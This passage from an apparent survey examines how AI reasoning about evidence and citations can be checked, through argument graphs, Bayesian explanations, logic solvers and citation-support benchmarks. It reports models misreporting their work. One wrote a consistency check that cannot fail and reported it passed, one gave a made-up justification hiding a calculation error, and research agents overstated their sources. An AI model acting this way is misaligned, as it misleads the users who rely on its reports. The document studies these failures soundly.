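The two groups also read the statute differently. It requires an intention to benefit unlawfully, deception, and a victim who hands something over as a result. The group without ChatGPT kept deception as a separate requirement, but the group with ChatGPT misread it as a kind of unlawful benefit. The study had only five participants, none of them an expert on fraud, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the mistake. But both sets of rules were well formed, so finding the mistake required knowledge of the law.

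### The briefs in Acheson Hotels v. Laufer

Bowers and Ludäscher describe a model charting a much larger dispute, the US Supreme Court case *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*. They use a dialogue about the case to illustrate their proposed system, TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), in which one model produces an answer with structured evidence, another scores it, and a third looks for gaps, for example by using Walton's critical questions. They have not yet evaluated the system.

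Deborah Laufer tested whether hotels complied with disability law. She sued Acheson Hotels over an online reservation system that didn't comply, although she had never intended to stay at the hotel. The Court had to consider whether she had standing, meaning the kind of injury that entitles a person to sue. The model first answered that she probably did, because a 1982 decision had allowed people who test for housing discrimination to sue. The user had no way to check this opinion and asked for a firmer answer.

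The model listed the filing dates of four briefs: one from the hotel company, one from Laufer, one from 18 disability rights organisations supporting her, and the company's reply. It then picked out two opposing arguments. The company argued that a lack of information is a concrete injury only if it has further consequences, while Laufer argued that discrimination is a concrete injury in itself. When the user asked for evidence that one argument attacked the other, the model quoted a passage from each brief and wrote that the passages "directly contradict each other".

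A judge could accept both passages, because the company's is about informational injuries and Laufer's is about discrimination. Laufer avoids the company's rule by describing her injury differently. On a chart, her argument should point to the step from the rule to the conclusion that she can't sue, not to the rule itself. The quotations are evidence that each side made its argument, but someone still has to judge how the two arguments are related.

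Next, the model converted all 164 pages of briefs into a graph of 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 supports. When the user asked how to verify that the graph was coherent, the model wrote a short program, which confirmed that both ends of all 92 links were arguments in the graph. This check would catch a broken reference, but it doesn't test whether the links are right. The graph would still have passed if the model had reversed every attack or picked the targets at random from its list of arguments.

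The program was also supposed to confirm that the attacks respected the order in which the parties filed their briefs. Its table of that order wrongly puts the organisations' brief before Laufer's, but the program never uses the table. It reads the labels at the two ends of each attack and prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing them, so this test can't fail. The model's output still included the claim that it had found no impossible orderings, with a caveat that an expert would need to check legal accuracy. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to look at the code and decide whether to trust it.

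Finally, the user asked which arguments survive all attacks. A program could compute this from the graph, but the model's answer doesn't list the survivors. Instead, it gives the most attacked argument, that Laufer personally experienced discrimination, and reports that 19 arguments oppose standing and 21 favour it, which "suggests a genuinely close case". These totals are only the number of arguments the model extracted from each side's briefs, 11 and 8 from the company's two and 10 and 11 from the two on Laufer's side. If the organisations had repeated a few more of Laufer's points, her lead would have grown. The Court later dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether she had standing, so there is no ruling to compare with the model's answer.

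### Explaining and building Bayesian networks

Keppens tested a later stage of the work by giving GPT-5.4 finished networks and asking it to explain their likelihood ratios. In the first version of the task, which Keppens ran 100 times on each of four networks, the model had to do the calculations itself. Its answers were right apart from rounding on two of the networks, including the four-node network about a trace on a victim.

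The third network had 14 variables and covered traces passing in both directions. Investigators had already found a trace on the suspect that matched the victim, and the model had to calculate how much a trace on the victim that matched the suspect would add. The correct ratio is about 18. In nearly half the runs the model answered about 390, which would be the ratio for the second trace if nobody had found the first. That answer is double counting, because a single contact can leave both traces. The first trace already makes contact more likely, so the second adds less.

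The explanations hid the mistake. In a typical wrong answer, the model wrote that 390 took the earlier trace into account. It then wrote that the earlier trace hadn't changed the figure and gave a made-up reason why it shouldn't.

In the last network, a juror learns after an acquittal that the defendant had committed earlier offences. The correct ratio is 0.66. This slightly favours innocence because an innocent person with a record is more likely to face a charge than one without. In 4 of the 100 runs, the model gave 1.21, which favours guilt.

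Keppens then had ordinary software calculate the ratio and the probabilities under each hypothesis, and told the model to use those figures without recalculating them. Every answer in the repeated test was correct. The explanations were also shorter, and when Keppens suggested that a ratio of 18 made the suspect 18 times more likely to be guilty, the model rejected this as an error. In a third version, Keppens also supplied the intermediate results that pass between neighbouring variables. The model then often explained why the earlier offences favoured innocence, where before it had mostly repeated the probabilities. Keppens judged the explanations' quality from a few examples, so the evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence about the figures.

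It therefore makes sense to leave the arithmetic to software, but this doesn't help if the network is wrong. If a model built a network that treated the three warehouse documents as independent, the software would still calculate the inflated probability of 94%.

To build a network from a written argument, someone has to choose the variables, draw the arrows and fill in the probabilities. Vlek developed a method for people to do this from rival stories about a crime, and tried it on a Dutch murder case. Researchers are now trying to automate parts of this work with language models. Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) work on the arrows in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models*, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) deals with the probabilities. The thesis *Novel Methods for Bayesian Networks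 Construction and Explanation using Natural Language* includes a benchmark for models that build networks. These methods are general, so good results with them wouldn't establish that a model can build a sound network from a criminal case file.

### Charting a model's own reasoning

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model charts the evidence in another model's answer and experts on evidence grade the chart. People wrote the scientific introductions, court cases and Acheson briefs, and a model's answers may contain different faults. Two recent workshops on AI and evidence covered related work. Judging by van Leeuwen and colleagues' summary, Bowers and Ludäscher gave the only talk about models building an argument graph at the December 2025 workshop. The June 2026 workshop had 12 papers, according to RELAF 2026's *Preface* (2026). Among them, Carneiro and colleagues extracted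 data, Scheffers studied people writing rules, and Keppens supplied ready-made networks.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026) gets closer, because it assesses reasoning that models write themselves. Each task gives the model a question, some facts and some rules. The test's designers recorded which conditions each rule depends on and which facts bear on each condition, so they can check whether the model's reasoning is complete as well as whether its decision is correct. This works when the rules come with the question, but nobody has a list of every generalisation that might connect a charging bench to a fire.

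A model could number its claims and state the links between them as it writes the answer, so that no one has to convert it afterward. That would leave less room for someone else to read the argument charitably, but the model could still invent a link or leave out the power log. A direct test could have both models and people chart answers with known faults, like the one about the warehouse. The most useful result would be how many faults were still visible in the charts and how many the converter had repaired without noting the change.

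## Can steps that do not follow be found automatically?

The easiest way to check a model's written reasoning is to ask another model whether each step follows. A model that grades another model's claims or steps is called a judge model. Judge models can read ordinary prose, but an early mistake in a chain of thought often misleads them about later steps. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from algebra. A problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, multiplies out to get 5x = 9x − 20 (it should get 9x − 21), and concludes that x = 5. The last step is correct algebra applied to a wrong equation, and a judge that has just read that equation may approve the step.

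### Judging each step from its premises

Premise-tree methods show the judge only part of the reasoning. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A model first finds the premises of every step. A judge model then checks each step on its own for calculation mistakes, and together with its premises for logical mistakes. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any sound step that depends on a faulty one. In the algebra example, it would mark "x = 5", so a reader would know to correct the equation and not the last line.

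They tested this on solutions to math word problems. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school arithmetic and 90% in competition problems, but about 30% of the links it drew in the latter were wrong. Missing a premise does more harm than adding one, because it makes a sound step look unsupported. Judging each step from its premises, rather than from the whole chain so far, made error identification more accurate by 6 to 16 percentage points.

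The method suits mathematical solutions because they state most of the premises each step depends on. In the warehouse case, the only stated premise for "a faulty charger caused the fire" is that the fire began at the charging bench. The method would give the judge the right question, but the judge would still have to decide whether that premise is enough.

### The solver test

A stricter test uses first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations, including statements about "all" or "some" things. To test whether premises guarantee a claim, a program called a solver searches for a way to make the premises and the negation of the claim all true. If there is none, the premises entail the claim.

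For the warehouse, write Bench(f) for "the fire began at the charging bench" and Charger(f) for "a faulty charger caused the fire". The solver receives:

- Bench(f)
- not Charger(f)

Both can be true, for instance if someone knocked over a candle at the bench, so the claim doesn't follow. Now add the missing generalisation:

- For every fire x, if Bench(x) then Charger(x)

This and Bench(f) together imply Charger(f), which contradicts "not Charger(f)". The three statements can't all be true, so the step passes.

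A second run, with the claim in place of its negation, shows whether the premises contradict the claim. Together, the two runs show whether the claim follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither.

The solver will certify any conclusion if the premises contradict one another, so a checker has to test them for consistency first. Suppose someone adds that the circuit was off, and that no charger causes a fire when its circuit is off. The premises now can't all be true, whatever else the solver receives, so it would certify both that a charger caused the fire and that no charger did. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) lists inconsistent assumptions, omitted premises and reversed entailments among the translation errors that can produce a valid result for the wrong problem. It describes training models to write translations closer to the original text.

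### VeriCoT

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) used a model to translate a chain of thought into logic and to find its missing premises. In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Under the rules, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies.

VeriCoT checks the steps in order. The first, that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, comes from the question. The second, that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, doesn't yet follow, because no formula so far connects ages with birth years. The model therefore proposes the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The solver confirms that this premise is consistent with the earlier statements and that the step now follows. The third step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with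 a parent qualifies, follows from the benefit rule, and the conclusion follows from the steps before it.

A step fails if the model can't translate it, if the step contradicts what came before, or if the model can't find premises that make it follow. The chain passes only if every step passes.

With the formulas Feng and colleagues give, VeriCoT would not report a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, although they write that it would. The premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a ten-year-old is within both limits. The solver should return "neither", and VeriCoT would then search for a premise to fill the gap. "Charlie was 15 or younger in 2023" would fill it without contradicting any earlier formula. An optional judge model, which reviews the added premises, would have to catch the mistake.

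Researchers tested VeriCoT on invented facts and rules (ProofWriter), biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ) and US tax law (SARA). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer models would probably translate more steps successfully. The accuracy of the failed chains in this table is calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passed chains (precision) | Correct answers, failed chains | Correct answers, all chains |
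|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Feng and colleagues say that passing strongly predicts a correct answer. That is fair for ProofWriter, where the rules are complete and artificial. For biomedical questions, a pass raises the chance of a correct answer only from 80% to 84%, and three-quarters of the chains don't pass.

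They also returned the failures to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. When it did so without the judge's comments, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify and had little effect on accuracy, which fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA.

### Checking steps as the model writes them

VeriCoT checks an answer after it is finished, when an early error may already have spoiled everything after it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next. The model must divide each step into the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logic and judges the assumptions, and the solver runs the test described above.

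LogicTrack combines the two results into a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit if the solver's result is inconclusive. If a step scores below 0.8, or the average for the chain falls below 0.5, the model receives a note of what went wrong and tries again. After two failed attempts at the same point, LogicTrack keeps the better one and moves on, so a finished chain can contain steps that never passed.

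Hu and colleagues tested seven small or lightweight models on eight datasets, which ranged from syllogisms to science questions and tax law. These are the averages for four of the models:

| Model | Correct answers, without → with LogicTrack | Correct answers with every step verified, without → with LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
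| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

Verification improved much more than accuracy, as it did with VeriCoT. An unverified step isn't necessarily wrong, since the translation may have failed or the question may have been too hard for the solver. Without LogicTrack, 63% of Gemini's steps were unverified, yet it had the most correct answers of the seven models. On tax law, LogicTrack increased Gemini's share of unverified steps from 55% to 68%.

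Accuracy can also rise while the share of steps that pass verification falls. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 6,000 chains, many of which included a rejected step followed by its correction. Without a solver, the trained model answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 57% for the untrained model with LogicTrack. But only 57% of the trained model's steps passed the solver's check, compared with 81% of the untrained model's.

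### Whether the steps reach the conclusion

An argument can contain only true statements and still not support its conclusion. In one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona is not big, but argued that Anne is big. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks for both this fault and bad steps.

Their system translates the problem and the model's reasoning into first-order logic. A theorem prover, which works much like the solver, labels each step true, false or unknown given the problem's original facts. The system then goes through the true steps in order, keeps each one that adds something new, and checks whether the kept steps entail the right answer. If they do, they form a complete path. The reasoning behind a correct answer is fully sound if every step is true and there is a complete path. Otherwise, it contains false or unknown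 steps, lacks a complete path, or both.

To test the system, Zheng and colleagues took 200 chains and damaged three-quarters of them in known ways, such as by removing key steps. The system sorted 99% of the chains correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-4o with only a prompt and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

They then examined 10,830 chains from ten models. On puzzles about invented categories ("every lorpus is a numpus"), over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's chains were fully sound. Some general-purpose models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, answered about as accurately, but their chains often lacked a complete path to the answer.

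For less artificial material, the available figures give only an upper limit on how often correct answers rest on flawed steps. In Feng and colleagues' results, 44% of the correct answers on ProofWriter, 74% on BioASQ and 83% on tax law came from chains that failed the check. In Hu and colleagues', about 70% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers had at least one unverified step before LogicTrack intervened. Many of those steps may have been sound but badly translated, and neither study shows how many.

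Translation was also the main problem for Zheng and colleagues. Their system failed to analyse about 1% of the chains on the two artificial datasets, but 32% on FOLIO, which describes real people and events in more natural English. In one case, the translation of "the South Korean boy band BtoB 4u" left out that BtoB 4u is a boy band, a fact the conclusion depended on.

The system also needs the right answer in advance. If the prover's verdict on the conclusion differs from the answer key, the system treats the translation as wrong and tries again. This works for comparing models on a test, but not for cases like the warehouse fire, where there is no answer key.

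Its labels are also more lenient than they appear. The prover tests each step against the problem's original facts, not against the steps the model derived it from, so a guess counts as true if the facts happen to imply it. Under the published procedure, a last line that merely restates the conclusion could also complete the path on its own.

### The leap moves into the premise

The warehouse step passed the solver test once someone supplied a generalisation about charging benches. As with the man who ran from the police, the doubt now applied to a premise, and the solver could not check whether that premise was true.

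A checker could avoid this by not adding premises, but then almost nothing passes. When Feng and colleagues turned off VeriCoT's search for premises, the pass rate fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 2.9% on BioASQ, and from 15.2% to 0.6% on tax law. People often leave out obvious premises, and models trained on their writing do the same.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict checker that combines premise trees with a solver and a web search for facts. The solver flags any small leap or unstated assumption. On 13 long chains of thought, with 1,171 checkable sentences, the system found 80% of the errors that people had marked, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. GPT-5, asked simply whether each sentence was wrong, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. Some of the system's false alarms may have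 come from the web search, which treats missing sources as an error. Chen and colleagues prefer too many flags to too few, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice a missed error. That is reasonable when someone is checking one important answer, but dismissing so many false alarms would be tiring across hundreds of answers.

If the checker does add premises, somebody has to decide whether they are acceptable, which was Wigmore's objection to writing generalisations down.

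Translation can also overstate a generalisation. The premise about charging benches was that such fires are "nearly always" the charger's fault. First-order logic has no direct equivalent of "nearly always", so the premise becomes "always", which is false. A strict judge should reject it, but a lenient one may accept it as a harmless simplification, and the argument then has a certificate for a conclusion stated as certain.

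VeriCoT's judge model accepted 84% of the common-sense premises on tax law and 93% on the biomedical questions. Those figures measure how often one model approved another model's premises, not how often the premises were true. LogicTrack's judge is instructed to be lenient and to flag only direct, unambiguous conflicts with the given facts. The generalisation about charging benches doesn't conflict with anything in the investigator's report, so a judge following those instructions wouldn't flag it. In a trial on tax law, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 73.2% whether or not LogicTrack used the judge.

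A premise is easier to judge when there is an agreed place to check it. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether two pieces of code were equivalent. One called a function named "has_value" and the other a function named "IsEmpty". The model answered that the two pieces were equivalent, on the grounds that the functions are opposites by common programming convention. This is a generalisation much like the one about charging benches, but anyone can check it by reading the two functions.

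The model gave eight wrong verdicts on 20 questions about equivalence, and the formal check caught six of them. The check tested only whether the model's claims about the code, if true, would establish its answer. Sistla and colleagues left checking those claims against the code for later work, and they relied on the user to specify what the claims had to establish.

### When support is only probable

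Strict logic doesn't suit most evidence, because new facts such as the warehouse's power log can't weaken a conclusion that already follows. Some logical languages avoid this problem by allowing rules with exceptions. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates rulebooks into such a language, so that an exception can override a general rule. The warehouse generalisation could become "a fire that begins at the bench is the charger's fault, unless the circuit was off". Adding the log would then withdraw the conclusion without making the premises inconsistent. On questions about contracts, tax, clinical trials and the game Dungeons & Dragons, the system improved models' answers by up to 5.5% on rules with exceptions and up to 13.2% on simple "if, then" rules. It helps a model answer questions but doesn't check reasoning the model has already written. It also can't express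 that a rule holds four times out of five.

ARES, a method by You and colleagues, instead gives each step a probability. It uses a model to estimate how likely a claim is to follow from a set of premises. For example, if a woman has put on running shoes and stretched by the pavement at sunset, the claim that she is going for an evening run might get 0.85. This step would fail a test of strict logic, although most people would consider it reasonable.

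ARES also accounts for doubt about earlier steps when it scores later ones. It works through the chain many times. On each run, it keeps or drops each claim at random according to the claim's probability, and judges later claims using only the ones it has kept. A claim's final score is its average over the runs.

Suppose the warehouse answer has two steps after the investigator's report: "a charger at the bench had a fault", then "that fault caused the fire". With invented numbers, the model gives the first claim 0.4. It gives the second 0.9 if the first is among the premises, and 0.1 if it isn't. The score for the second claim is

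0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

A judge that accepted each claim as it read would have given 0.9. The original evidence can also start with a probability below 1, which would suit a power log whose clock may be wrong.

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a chain of *m* steps, every score will be within ε of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of runs is at least

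ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and 90% confidence, this comes to 265 runs. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the model wrongly rates a weak step at 0.95, extra runs will estimate that rating more precisely but won't correct it.

ARES did best on very long artificial reasoning chains, where errors could spread through many steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its flags that are right, was 90.3%, 27.6 points ahead of the next method. It had no advantage on PRMBench, a set of reasoning chains with labelled errors. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0% and a judge that read the whole chain scored 64.3%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 63.6% and the judge scored 67.5%.

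These tests measure how well ARES separates good steps from bad ones. They don't show whether claims that score 0.85 are true about 85% of the time, which matters more for someone deciding whether to act on a conclusion about a fire.

The scores also differ from likelihood ratios, because they depend partly on how likely a claim was beforehand. "The warehouse had a roof" would score close to 1 after any report about the fire, even one that did not support it. To measure what the report contributes, a checker could ask for the claim's probability with and without the report among the premises, and compare the odds. If a high score barely changed when the report was removed, this would show that the model had cited evidence that did little to support its claim.

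## Do the cited sources support the claims as strongly as they are stated?

The premises of a model's argument often come from sources it cites. For each citation, a checker can ask whether the source exists, whether it is about the right topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether it supports the claim as strongly and broadly as the model states it.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an answer that says men were more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362. The answer cites a source with evidence that men "may have been more susceptible". The claim passes the first three tests because the source is real, is about that plague, and gives some reason to believe the claim. It fails the last test because the answer states a cautious finding as fact. This is overstatement, a kind of unsupported step in which the evidence would justify a weaker version of the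 same claim.

### Real sources, relevant sources and supporting sources

The first question, whether the source exists, is the easiest because a checker can look it up. Doing so still catches many errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. But most bad citations can pass this test. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers gave models 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases and looked up every paper the models cited in PubMed, a database of medical research. When prompted to cite sources, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 PubMed numbers, of which 34 didn't exist, 455 belonged to real papers on other subjects, and 88 belonged to relevant papers.

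Models that search the web cite relevant pages much more often, but those pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Nearly every link in GPT-5.4's reports worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but only 48% of the pages supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support, at 77%. Some of these failures may be unfair to the models, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover.

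More searching made citations less likely to support the sentences they were attached to. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

Judge models can also mistake relevance for support. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations and changed only the page number, so that each pointed to the wrong page of the same case. Each model read the cited page and decided whether it supported the lawyer's or judge's statement. In court opinions, the 14 model configurations caught between 37% and 61% of the wrong pages, but nearly all citations to an entirely different case.

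In one example, the statement quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but the substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the rule. When Verma told the models to check that quoted words were on the page, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations.

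Model judges do better on some legal tasks. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, and the best reached 97% accuracy. The models were still worse at detecting when an opinion lacked support for a claim than when it contradicted the claim.

### Five ways to overstate a source

Wang and colleagues built a test called ForceBench for the fourth question. Each item has one passage and two claims, one that the passage justifies and one that goes further in a single respect. These are examples of the five kinds:

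| What changes | Claim the source justifies | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Taking it results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | Levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin for children with a type of prolonged seizure | It was not superior for patients with such seizures |
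| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | There are currently nine |
| Number | A person with Ebola typically infects around 1.5 to 2.0 others | A person with Ebola infects 2.0 others |

The people who labelled the pairs ignored whether the claims were true. A source that reports only an association doesn't establish that valproate causes these disorders, though other research may.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim overstates its source or has no support from it at all. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source passage reports that the drug olaparib helped patients whose ovarian cancer had returned, but the claim is about patients who receive it after their first treatment. Checkers may disagree about which problem this is, depending on how much they think the two groups of patients have in common.

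For ForceBench, four judge models scored both claims in 198 pairs. A judge fails on a pair if it gives the overstated claim a score at least as high as the justified one:

failure rate = (number of pairs where score(overstated) ≥ score(justified)) / (number of pairs)

The judges failed on 47.2% of pairs when asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and on 24.5% when asked whether it justified the claim at full strength. Listing the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt did not change the second figure. The improvement therefore seems to come from asking about strength at all, which is an easy change for anyone who already uses a judge model.

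A simple program that counted the words each claim shared with the passage failed on 33% of pairs, compared with 47.2% for the judges. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges because they chose from a few labels, so they often gave both claims the same score, and ForceBench counts a tie as a failure. The published averages imply that nearly all the failures under the better prompt were ties, where the judge accepted both claims, rejected both or gave no usable answer. A judge that rejects both has caught the overstatement, but it would also reject a carefully worded answer.

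These figures can't show how often models overstate their sources, because Wang and colleagues picked passages with clear limits that a claim could exceed.

### Conclusions that draw on many sources

ForceBench compares one claim with one passage, but the main conclusions of a research report usually draw on several sources. Each citation can be in order while the conclusion is still too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing, because the model has turned mixed or limited findings into one decisive statement. They measure it with SmoothScore, in which models carry out five steps:

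1. Extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with all their hedges and conditions.
2. Search every document the report cites for relevant evidence. A "support agent" looks for findings that favour the conclusion, and a "skeptic agent" looks for findings that contradict or limit it.
3. Work out which aspects of the conclusion the documents discuss, and merge duplicates.
4. Sort the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point sit side by side.
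5. Score the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to how much it would have to change to match the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, and a 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means its main direction still holds, but something important must change, such as its scope or certainty. A 4 means it needs substantial narrowing or rebalancing, and a 5 means it needs replacing.

In one example, the question was which of two approaches to building models that handle both text and images looked more promising. GPT-5.6 Luna favoured image tokens, which represent a picture as units much like words, over diffusion, which forms a picture by gradually removing noise. The support agent found that Emu3, a token model, had beaten the diffusion model SDXL in human ratings, but the skeptic agent found a table in the same paper where Emu3 did worse than SDXL on an automated test. In other cited papers,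 diffusion or mixed designs did as well or better, and the conclusion scored 4.

The score isn't a count of findings for and against. One report forecast that a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) would become a mainstream part of training models to reason. The agents collected 61 findings for this forecast and 77 against it, but it scored only 2. Most of the findings against it were about where the method works badly or what other methods work, and a method can be mainstream without being the best everywhere.

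Singha Roy and colleagues applied SmoothScore to seven systems, using 125 questions from four datasets. The largest, ResearcherBench, has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Mean score, ResearcherBench | Scored 3 or higher | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 3 or higher, range over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% | 23–32% |
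| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 45–54% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% | 55–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% | 59–68% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% | 85–93% |

Claude Opus 5.5 left out an important qualification far more often than Luna did, but both rarely distorted the evidence badly. Gemini Deep Research badly distorted it in about a third of its conclusions. In a report on fake GPS signals, it concluded that combining satellite positioning with other sensors ensures that a fake signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". Its evidence was that these combinations often detect fake signals or reduce their effect, with known delays and failures.

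### How much the scores depend on the judge

The judge in the table was GPT-5. To test it, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

This is good agreement for a subjective scale, but the headline figures depend on whether a conclusion scores 2 or 3. The first researcher gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher. GPT-5's scores also differed more between systems. Its mean scores were 1.71 for Luna and 3.04 for Gemini Deep Research, while the first researcher's were 1.96 and 2.71.

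Other judges were harsher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same score as the first researcher on 27% of the conclusions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 19%. Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna a mean score of 2.88, higher than the 2.60 that GPT-5 gave DR Tulu on the same set, so a score means little unless we know which judge gave it.

The ranking is more trustworthy because GPT-5, both other judges and the first researcher all put Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini Deep Research third, the only three systems in this comparison. Their agreement makes it less likely that GPT-5 put Luna first because both are OpenAI models.

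Agreement on scores doesn't show whether the agents found the right evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the agents' evidence to Luna and Sonnet 5 and asking them to revise their reports. On a separate marking scheme written by experts, Luna's reports gained 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's gained 12.0. Revising without the evidence added about one point or less. The agents evidently found things that mattered to the experts, though they could still have missed others.

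### Reading the sources before citing them

Smoothing probably happens partly because the systems don't read much of what they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise relied on short extracts in its search results. Sonnet 5 fetched the full page for 2%, but its search results were encrypted, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much text it saw. The limits of a finding often appear deep in a paper, where an extract won't include them.

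Singha Roy and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave the models the full text of the documents, and they instructed the models to state the conditions of each result, say where sources disagree, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly justify it.

| Share of conclusions scored 3 or higher | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
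| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy helped on its own, but the two together worked much better, which makes sense because a model can't report a condition it hasn't read.

### Support in medical answers

The most detailed recent measurements of citation support come from medicine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and asked 222 questions about them. The models had to back every claim with an exact quotation. These are the results for five of them, as percentages of all their claims:

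| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports all of it | Full support in quotation or elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

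Most of the shortfall behind Claude Opus 5's 37.1% comes from incomplete quotations rather than exaggeration. In one answer, it recommended telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, to be started at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation covered the aspirin and not the starting date. Zhang and colleagues sorted 401 such shortfalls for this model and found that 347 were added details. In the other 54, the model had strengthened a recommendation, widened the group of patients or turned an association into a cause. Those 54 are about 8% of the claims for which it gave a quotation, which is a fairer estimate of how often it overstated its evidence.

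The conditions were favourable because the researchers had a model generate the questions from the guidelines, so they expected the guidelines to contain the answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked the AI-written summaries that the public sees above the search results. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that cited them, give or take about 12 percentage points. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head. The summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

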